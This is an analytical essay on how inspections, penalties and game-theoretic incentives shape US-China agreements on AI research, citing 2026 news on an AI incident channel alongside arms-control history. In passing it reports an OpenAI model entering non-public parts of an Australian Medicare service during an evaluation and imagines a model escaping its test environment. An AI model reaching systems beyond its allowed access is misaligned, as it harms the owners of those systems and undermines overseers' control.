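# Credible Enforcement and Cooperation in AI Research Agreements

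## What enforcement and cooperation mean between AI rivals

Agreements on AI research commit rival states, or a government and the companies it regulates, to limits on how they develop advanced AI. In a simple case, two states agree not to let AI systems design their own successors without human supervision. Each may send inspectors to the other's data centres, and both know that cheating could bring retaliation, perhaps a cut in chip supplies or something harsher. Relations might grow calmer because each government can check what it previously had to guess, or more hostile because each has let a rival's officials into some of its most sensitive buildings and knows that the rival has a punishment ready.

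As of December 2026, no international AI agreement appears to combine inspections with penalties, so the evidence comes mostly from arms control, industrial regulation, formal models and laboratory experiments. Each resembles AI only in part. Missile silos are easier to count than training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model), and experiments in which students risk a few dollars don't reproduce the stakes for a government that fears losing a war.

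### Compliance, depth and goodwill

People use "cooperation" to mean at least three different things, and enforcement may not move them all in the same direction. Compliance means doing what an agreement requires, however little that is. Depth is how much the agreement changes what the parties do, compared with what they would have done without it. Goodwill is their willingness to share information, give each other the benefit of the doubt and work together beyond what the rules require.

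Suppose two governments agree to notify each other before any training run above a certain amount of computing power. At first there is no penalty for failing to report, and each side reports all but a few of its large runs. Engineers also voluntarily share informal accounts of near misses, such as a model that got out of its test environment. Then the governments agree that if one side fails to report a run, the other will suspend chip exports to it for a year. Compliance rises until both sides report every large run. But goodwill falls. Lawyers now read every message before it is sent, because an account of a near miss might also be evidence of a violation, and the engineers stop sharing informal reports.

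A credible penalty may make an agreement deeper or shallower, depending on the negotiators. It may let a government accept a stricter threshold, because the government no longer fears being the only one to respect it. Or the negotiators, expecting the penalty to be enforced, may hold out for a threshold so high that neither country planned to cross it. Both countries would then comply perfectly with an agreement that changed nothing, so a high compliance rate is weak evidence that enforcement works. The example is invented, and how often real penalties have these effects is an empirical question.

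### Verification, penalties and unspoken threats

Verification means the methods one party uses to check whether another is keeping the rules. One method is an inspection right, which is an agreed entitlement to examine another party's sites, equipment or records. A government can also learn a lot from satellite images or chip sales without entering the other country. Even when every party complies, the access needed to prove it may expose secrets that a rival could exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

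Enforcement is how the parties respond to what verification finds. It is credible when they expect a breach to have consequences. A government with excellent verification may still lack credible enforcement if it would leave a detected breach unpunished, either because sanctions would hurt its own exporters or because it fears retaliation. Enforcement can also fail when governments punish on thin evidence, because a state that expects penalties whether or not it complies gains little by complying. Enforcement therefore depends on assurance, a believable promise that the other side will not punish or exploit a party that complies.

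Penalties also differ in how openly the parties state them. The parties can write down in advance who decides whether a breach has occurred, what the penalty is and how it ends. An unspoken threat relies on what a state could do without an agreement, such as cutting off trade, breaking into the rival's networks or sabotaging a data centre. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence, relies on threats to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance. The target of an unwritten threat has to guess what will trigger it and how severe the response will be, which could plausibly make it suspicious. But a government can quietly drop a threat it never made in public, whereas it would look weak if it failed to enforce a written penalty.

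### States and companies

Questions of enforcement and cooperation arise both between rival states and between a regulator and an AI company. A regulator acts under a law that the company can escape only by leaving the market. Courts can hear the company's complaints, and the regulator does not normally compete with the firm it inspects. Rival states have no such authority above them. The inspector works for a competitor, and a punished state can retaliate. A finding that firms respond well to fines, for instance, is therefore only a starting point for judging how China or the United States would respond to sanctions.

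The relationships also depend on each other. Private companies do much of the training of frontier models, so a government that promises restraint to a foreign rival has to secure it at home first. The rival could mistake weak domestic enforcement for deliberate cheating.

### The security dilemma

The main theoretical reason to worry that enforcement will backfire is the security dilemma. When one state takes measures for its own safety, a rival that cannot see the motive treats them as a threat and takes measures of its own, which the first state sees as confirming its fears. Both can end up less safe than they began, even though neither wanted to attack. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and observers cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to fit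 the second condition rather well, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in a rival's.

Enforcement tools can also be read in two ways. A state that can disable a rival's data centre in response to cheating can also do so when the rival has complied. Inspectors looking for violations can also collect trade secrets. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race, so reading these tools as hostile can lead both states to race.

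In November 2026, the US and Chinese governments described several of their own AI measures as protective, though the other side could take them as hostile. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked about the agreement on 16 November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to ideological lines and to closed,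 exclusive circles in AI, as the China News Service reporter 曾 (Zeng Yue, 2026) records in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Two Chinese ministries had meanwhile proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, citing the risk that the technology might escape control or spread improperly, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports.

These episodes fit the security dilemma, but they do not prove that it explains them. In a security dilemma, both sides mainly want to be safe and misjudge each other. If one side wants dominance, its rival's alarm is correct and better communication will not remove it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that President Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. Some of the hostility is therefore probably plain competition.

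Accidents are a clearer case for the theory because they would involve a real misreading. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* summarises Christopher LaRoche's warning that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for when an AI incident warrants notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack. The same article describes roughly this kind of event between friendly countries. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If a Chinese company's model had done this to an American agency, officials would have had to decide, probably in a hurry, whether it was an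 accident or espionage.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The two governments began to address this problem in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to a 24 September statement by China's Commerce Ministry, the countries had held a first dialogue on AI during their latest round of trade talks. Xi Jinping was then on a state visit to Washington, and by its end the two sides had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

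ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side, and they match closely but not completely. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". The American text also uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, throughout, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The American term is easy to misread because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, and the dialogue is not limited to such systems.

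Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, so the channel's central duty remains unsettled. The two sides also see its wider purpose differently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the summit's results came out, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026).

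It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. In New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States had begun work on a new round of AI dialogue with China, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). This could mean either talks or preparations for talks. Bessent expected the countries to compare how they review advanced models before release and how they keep people responsible for oversight. A week later, EconoTimes reported, the governments had still not announced a date, and China's public summary did not mention the work areas Bessent had listed. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced since then that it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in person in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither side seems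 to have called that meeting a session of the dialogue.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

The leaders met in Shenzhen during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to deal with its security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He said competition between the countries would not affect this understanding.

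The scope of the promise shifts within that interview. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" that AI makes, then of "major military actions", and later of "major" operations that no one should launch without a human being involved. A rule about any decision might cover software that picks out targets or routes supplies, while a rule about launching major operations would exclude most of that software and may require little that either army does not already do. The detailed account also comes from an American official speaking on television. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Verification would be hard in any case, because a foreign observer has few ways of telling whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely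 approved it.

On the public record, none of these arrangements contains an inspection right or a penalty. The dialogue obliges the parties to exchange views. The incident channel relies on the government whose model has misbehaved to report it. If that government stays silent, the other side has no agreed right to check and no agreed response. The Shenzhen understanding has no published text that could be used to identify a breach. In the terms set out above, compliance is easy, depth looks slight, and the channel in particular depends on goodwill. The channel may still be useful, because a government that has just had an accident and fears that its rival will mistake it for an attack has a selfish reason to report it.

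That reason is weaker when the incident is embarrassing or reveals something about a secret project, and some commentators want firmer duties. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the governments first agree at the November talks on what counts as a major risk, and then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and how to deal with a party that fails to report. Abiri thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests a more modest start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could hinder even that.

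Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they took up the proposal for consequences, a government would have more reason to report an incident it would rather hide. It would also have more reason to bargain for a narrow definition of "incident" before agreeing.

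## How much punishment agreed rules need

Whether the US-China incident channel needs penalties depends on why a government would fail to report. If a government gains from silence even when its rival reports honestly, it will probably stay silent unless it faces a penalty. If it stays silent only because it expects its rival to do the same, evidence that the rival is reporting may be enough. Game theorists model the first case as a prisoner's dilemma and the second as a trust dilemma, and researchers disagree about which one describes competition over advanced AI.

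### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In both models, two countries choose at the same moment whether to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive work, or to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, score each outcome by how good it is for a country:

| Outcome for a country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
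|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival restrains, the country gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. Promises don't help, because each country would do better by breaking its own. A penalty of more than 2 points for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. A penalty between 1 and 2 points would turn the game into a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather restrain if the other did, but race if the other raced.

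In the trust dilemma, a country that is sure its rival will restrain itself has no reason to cheat, because mutual restraint is worth 5 and racing alone is worth 3. With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected value once a government thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to restrain itself. Verification can give a government that confidence without changing the payoffs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that people who favour a race treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, and they revise the scores to turn it into a trust dilemma. They lower the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI. They lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader's will. A rival that falls behind could steal the leading model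 or sabotage the project. They raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would itself reduce the dangers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the ranking of the outcomes matters, not the exact numbers. But the ranking depends heavily on the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Before that step, racing alone is also worth 3, so a government would lose nothing by racing if its rival held back, and would do better by racing if its rival raced too. The increase assumes that cooperation delivers its benefits, which is a lot to assume when the question is whether the parties will cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think enforcement is needed. Given the stakes, they think it would have to be very strong and perhaps respond to quite small breaches, but they find few concrete proposals for it and offer only one example,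 severe economic sanctions.

### Which game the AI race resembles

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, sets out a condition that separates the two games. In its model, two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. The winner receives A and the other country receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

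When its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. On average this gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it pays c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game with the same structure as the trust dilemma if the left side is smaller than c.

Suppose that winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a one in four chance of winning against an accelerating rival. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from one half to three quarters, a gain of 0.25 × 80, or 20. If the shared danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, both race. If it lowers each payoff by 30, each country prefers caution as long as the other is cautious.

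With the same invented numbers, when the danger reduces a country's payoff by 10, any penalty above 10 removes the gain from accelerating alone. But if the rival is already accelerating, the danger exists anyway and a country that joins in still gains 20, so only a penalty above 20 would keep it cautious. A penalty that deters countries from starting a race may therefore not be enough to stop one already under way.

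Abraham and colleagues say that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma if both governments believe the advantage of coming first outweighs the danger. Despite its title, their report does not estimate how often this is so. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should believe the danger outweighs the advantage. If superintelligence would let its first owner overpower a nuclear-armed state, as that case holds, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. Losing control of such a system would be as bad as losing a war, and the few people in charge of it could overturn their own country's government. Informed governments should therefore prefer that nobody build it, and each should hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

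In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. A government facing these payoffs should restrain if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They therefore think verification can work without being perfect, because a government needs less certainty the worse the race looks compared with mutual restraint. They are much less hopeful about penalties. They argue that when survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states can change which choice is better.

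They also give an example in which a government races anyway. American officials think they have a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which they consider equally disastrous. By these estimates, racing halves the risk of disaster. If inspections lowered their estimate of the chance that China would build one to below 10%, the officials would choose not to race, even without a penalty.

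Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated play in a more recent RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's model, the United States and China sabotage each other when they play once, even though cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do destabilising new weapons and the option of striking first. Conditions for cooperation could appear only once Root adds cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

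In all three analyses, fear of a shared disaster makes cooperation easier, but none of them shows how afraid governments are, and there is little evidence on that. Trump's emphasis on beating China does not suggest that he sees a trust dilemma. The two governments may also see the situation differently, although Abraham and colleagues assume that both see the same risks and rewards. In the numerical example, if one government rated the danger at 10 and the other rated it at 30, the first would race regardless, and the second, expecting this, would race too. One government that sees a prisoner's dilemma is enough to start a race, so relying on reassurance alone would be risky.

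The amount of punishment needed may also differ from rule to rule. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, counts notification procedures for nuclear accidents among the agreements that need no enforcement, because neither side gains by departing from them on its own. Much of the AI incident channel could be like this, since both governments benefit from knowing whom to call and what to say. By contrast, a government could gain from breaking a duty to disclose an accident in a secret project, or a limit on training runs, while its rival complied.

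### Why the speed of detection matters

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so each can deter cheating without a court by threatening to stop cooperating. The threat works only if they care about the future and do not know when their dealings will end. If they knew which round was the last, they would cheat in it, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, or in any earlier one.

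The following illustration uses invented numbers. In each period a country gets 3 if both restrain, 4 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it restrains alone. Each government restrains until the other races, and then races for ever. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one point received next period. A government that always restrains gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − d) today. A government that cheats gets 4 now and 1 in every later period, worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

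3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/3. That is a low bar. A government has only to value the next period at a third of the present one.

The threat is so effective because the cheater is still there to suffer the punishment. With advanced AI it might not be. Suppose a cheater has a probability q of winning outright before the punishment begins, and that if it wins it goes on earning 4 in every later period. The condition becomes

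d(1 − q) ≥ 1/3

If q is one-half, d must be at least two-thirds. If q is two-thirds or more, the threat to resume racing cannot deter cheating, however patient the government is.

Faster detection helps by giving the cheater less time to win. Suppose each month of undetected racing brings a one-in-ten chance of outright victory. If inspectors find the project within a month, q is 0.1 and d needs to be only about 0.37. If they take a year, q rises to about 0.72 and the threat fails. A harsher punishment could make up for some of the delay, but with q at 0.8 and d at 0.9, it would have to leave the cheater with about −1.6 in every period, which is worse than the 0 it would get by restraining while its rival raced. Slow detection could thus push governments towards threats far more severe than a return to competition.

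Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) derives a similar condition for agreements in general. In its model, whether the parties can enforce an agreement depends on the time it takes to detect a breach multiplied by the rate at which they discount the future. Halving the detection time therefore helps as much as halving the discount rate, and governments can shorten the detection time.

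Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version of their game, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end it. When arrival is unlikely, the ordinary returns of each round matter most, and the threat of permanent acceleration can sustain caution as long as mutual caution yields higher returns than mutual acceleration before AGI arrives. When arrival is likely, the prize for developing AGI first matters more and the threat of future punishment matters less. They hold the chance of arrival fixed across rounds. If it rose over time, as it presumably would, an agreement might hold for years and then fail as AGI got closer.

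Quick punishment is also risky, because early evidence is often wrong. Downs points out that governments that retaliate against every apparent breach will sometimes punish a government that complied, which may then retaliate. When monitoring is unreliable, he prefers a heavy penalty that the parties apply only on strong evidence. This is sensible for trade or pollution, but in AI a cheater may achieve its aim during the months it takes to gather that evidence.

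### Deeper agreements and heavier penalties

The illustration has only one possible rule, but real negotiators choose how strict a rule to adopt. A party usually gains more by breaking a stricter rule. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, show this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. Both gain from cutting tariffs together, but each is tempted to raise its own while the other's stay low, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. If one country cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a set number of periods.

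A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, and even the threat of endless punishment supports a cut of no more than 37.19%. Beyond that point, both countries would still gain from a deeper treaty, but neither could trust the other to keep it. These figures assume a discount factor of 0.95 and particular benefits from trade, so they can't be used to estimate how far an AI agreement could go. The relationship between depth and punishment is more general, and it probably holds more strongly for AI. A country that cheats on tariffs only gains some exports for a while, but one that cheats on an AI agreement could put itself beyond the reach of punishment.

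The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on what the cheater stands to gain, not on the harm to the victim, so effective punishment can look unfair. A secret training run might give a developer a large lead while doing no measurable damage to a rival for months. A penalty proportional to that damage would be too weak to deter anyone.

### The managerial view

Many international lawyers think this approach misreads why states break agreements. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom set out to cheat. They usually fall short because a treaty is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed. Chayes and Chayes add that a treaty needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance. Downs and colleagues call scholars with this view the managerial school, since they treat a breach as a problem for the parties to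 manage together. These scholars recommend clearer rules, help with settling disputes, technical and financial assistance, and more transparency. They think transparency can deter cheating even without sanctions, because a state that expects to be found out expects to gain less.

The managerial school also objects to punishment on practical grounds. Sanctions are costly to impose. They work best against weak countries, and usually only the major powers can impose them alone, which makes them look illegitimate. Retaliation within a treaty can hurt states that have complied while barely affecting the offender. It can also start a cycle of reprisals that does more damage than the original breach.

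Some AI breaches would fit this account. If a company misjudged how much computing power a training run would use, its government might miss a reporting deadline without knowing that the run existed. Punishing that government would teach it little, whereas a clearer definition and a better domestic reporting system would fix the problem. But a government that wants to cheat can also use ambiguity or incapacity as an excuse. Downs notes that states often leave a treaty vague on purpose, and that they decide for themselves how much to spend on carrying it out.

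The managerial school's best evidence is that most states comply with most treaties although punishment is rare. Downs and colleagues accept both facts but think they show very little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare the managerial argument to that of a school official who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. States may likewise sign shallow agreements, which need little enforcement. Punishment would also be rare if the threat of it worked.

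Downs and colleagues examined how much US arms control agreements since 1945 had required of the parties. Many required little. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, when the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and the parties often broke it. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced, which is hard to attribute to ambiguous wording.

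Some agreements count against their argument. The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, reduced conventional forces in Europe and cut strategic arsenals were deep but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can say what its government would have done without the treaties. This is a fair point about the later agreements but less convincing for the missile treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

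Oil pollution at sea is the most instructive of their cases because the rules changed while the industry stayed the same. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. The regime then began requiring tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily check. Port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. The managerial school credits the transparency, while Downs and colleagues credit the threat of detention. Both probably mattered, but their effects can't be separated because they were introduced together. The case does suggest that negotiators should choose rules whose violations are easy to see. For instance,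 a limit on a physical feature of a data centre may be easier to enforce than a limit on what a model can do.

Downs later looked for a broader pattern in fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. He and his colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement. Deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, and the correlation between the scores was strong, at 0.74 out of a possible 1.

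The correlation is still weaker evidence for enforcement than it looks. Downs measured depth by how much states' behaviour had changed since they signed, which includes changes they might have made anyway. For example, chemical companies developed substitutes for ozone-damaging gases, which made it much easier for governments to phase those gases out. The correlation also shows only that states attach penalties to demanding agreements, and states could be wrong to think they need penalties to secure compliance. Downs admits that the proper test would compare deep agreements that differ only in their enforcement, and there are too few unenforced ones to run it. He has only isolated cases, such as a series of ambitious, weakly enforced fishing agreements with poor compliance. None of the fifty agreements concerned a technology that either side expected to decide a military contest.

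### Why lasting agreements are harder to reach

A long future gives governments more to lose by cheating, but Fearon shows that it also makes them bargain harder. Before two states can enforce an agreement, they have to settle on one, and they usually want different terms. If the agreement will last for decades, even a small difference in the terms is worth a great deal, so each side has reason to hold out for the version it prefers.

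Fearon models this as a contest of endurance. Two states prefer either of two agreements to none, but disagree about which is better. Until one gives way, both are harmed by having no agreement. When there is a delay, its expected length is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so states that are half as impatient take twice as long on average to settle. The delay is also longer when the two agreements are further apart, and shorter when going without an agreement does more harm.

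A permanent ceiling on the size of training runs would be hard to agree on. The country that was ahead when the ceiling took effect might stay ahead, so each government would want to choose the date and the threshold. Strong enforcement would make agreement harder, because governments can accept poor terms more easily when they expect to evade or renegotiate them.

One way to shorten negotiations is to agree for a shorter period. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when the gains from cooperating last only a limited time. A two-year ceiling with a renewal date would give them less to fight over, but it would also leave a cheater with less future cooperation to lose. A serious AI accident might also speed up the talks by making delay look more dangerous. The model is very simple. Real negotiators can split the difference or trade one issue for another, so the general tendency matters more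 than the exact relationship.

Fearon also expects a selection effect in negotiations. Governments have little reason to bargain seriously over rules they know they cannot enforce. If talks break down over terms, both sides may therefore have thought enforcement was possible, while quick agreement on a vague statement may mean that neither expected it to bind. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI could be an example of the latter.

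### When heavy penalties keep parties out

A penalty that makes members comply may also deter other governments from joining, because even an honest government could be wrongly accused. Suppose an agreement is worth 2 points a year to a government that intends to keep every rule, but the government sees a one-in-twenty chance each year of being punished for something it did not do. If the penalty is more than 40 points, the government would expect to lose more than it gains by joining.

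Governments may also want to keep the option of breaking a rule in an emergency. Downs uses this to explain the weak penalties of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty from the late 1940s to the 1990s. Politicians wanted open trade in most years, but they knew that in a severe recession they might have to protect some industry. So they preferred penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to accept when the political need was great. An AI agreement might need similar flexibility, perhaps for a government that discovers an urgent military threat, but allowing breaches would be much more dangerous because a single one could be decisive.

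Some scholars, whom Downs calls transformationalists, go further and argue that strong enforcement stops cooperation from growing. They want nearly every state to join on easy terms because they expect discussion and shared information to change what governments want, and they think penalties make this discussion adversarial. *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* notes some related evidence from private contracts, where coercive sanctions may crowd out the parties' own efforts to keep a bargain. Experiments on punishment test this mechanism more directly.

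Downs compared the two approaches within his set of environmental agreements. Fourteen were inclusive, with soft commitments and wide membership. Seven began with fewer members and stronger enforcement, then admitted others over time. The typical strict agreement was 53% deeper than the typical inclusive one, and nearly a third of the inclusive agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements still attracted new members, increasing their membership by an average of 308%. The comparison is suggestive at best, because only seven agreements were strict and a small group can grow by a large percentage after admitting a few members.

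The strategy also has a condition that AI may not meet. Downs says a small, strict agreement has to produce substantial benefits for its first members while others stay outside, and he doubts this is possible in some areas of security. A few countries that clean up a shared sea get some of the benefit themselves, whereas a few that limit AI research while the United States or China carries on may only fall behind.

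The two governments could instead start with a narrow rule and add penalties as they tighten it. Trade rules developed roughly this way. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers and created the World Trade Organization, they also made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Downs thinks they would not have accepted the deeper cuts otherwise. But the change took from 1947 to 1995, and many of the people now making decisions about AI expect AGI within ten years.

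## What inspections reveal and what they expose

To detect cheating quickly enough to deter it, a government usually has to put inspectors or instruments inside its rival's data centres, which also hold commercial and military secrets. Inspections can therefore alarm the government being inspected even when they reassure its rival.

### The steps of an inspection

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses a similar agreement to examine which lessons of arms control apply to AI. Inspection begins with each government declaring its large data centres, the chips in them and the runs it has planned. If the declaration matches what the rival already knows from satellite images and chip sales, the rival can relax a little. If it contains a mistake, the rival may suspect a lie, even if a company merely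 miscounted its chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

Inspectors then ask for access to the site. A government that agrees quickly makes a good impression, while stalling looks like guilt, although the government may be hiding something other than a violation. Iraq, for example, blocked inspectors in the 1990s to protect Saddam Hussein's regime from overthrow, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Granting access is probably the most alarming step for the host, because visitors can recruit informants, learn about the site's security and see what else goes on there.

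Once inside, the inspectors count chips, read power meters or check network records. Readings from an instrument that both governments have examined beforehand are harder to dispute than an inspector's impressions, but they can still reveal more than the host intended. Daley warns that a series of reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Analysts with better AI might extract still more from the stored data years later.

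The inspectors next report whether the evidence fits the declaration. Many results are neither clearly clean nor clearly suspicious, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley says both numbers were political judgements, not seismological ones. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Governments can also respond too weakly to a finding. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process.

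The last step is consultation, when the accused government explains itself. This is the best chance to clear up a miscount before anyone retaliates, though a cheater can also use it to delay. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the US-China incident channel as a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The channel would consist mostly of declaration and consultation, with no access or measurement in between.

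### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman argue that the conflict between proof and secrecy is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another tries to deter it by offering a deal and watching for cheating. Leaving out discounting, the first state keeps the deal if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches the work if it has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal, which the cheater loses if the other side finds out. G is how much better off the cheater would be if it succeeded than if it were punished, and k is the cost of trying.

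In a hypothetical case where λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2, monitoring has to catch at least one-third of unfinished cheating. If G, the value of success, is 200 instead, monitoring has to catch at least about 89%. So the more decisive a government expects advanced AI to be, the more closely its rival needs to watch it.

There is also an upper limit on how thorough inspections can be. If inspectors learn too much about the host's weaknesses, the state that sent them may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. Suppose any inspections that catch more than 60% of cheating would reveal this much. In the first example, the parties could settle on any detection rate between one-third and 60%. In the second, they could not agree at all, even though both would prefer a deal to a race. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold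 when both states can arm.

In the model, if inspections revealed whether the host was complying and exposed nothing else, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would be no better off than if it had armed openly without a deal. The states would have to trust the inspections, but they would not need to trust each other's intentions. This result assumes that inspections never lead to a false accusation against an honest state. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results much, but that a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain.

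The history of arms control between the world wars fits the model well. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them under construction. They never managed to limit armies or air forces, because those limits would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspections partly because its military stocks were low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. AI inspections could expose similar weaknesses, such as a shortage of working chips.

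A third party could get around the problem by seeing everything and reporting only whether the host has complied. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and free of spies.

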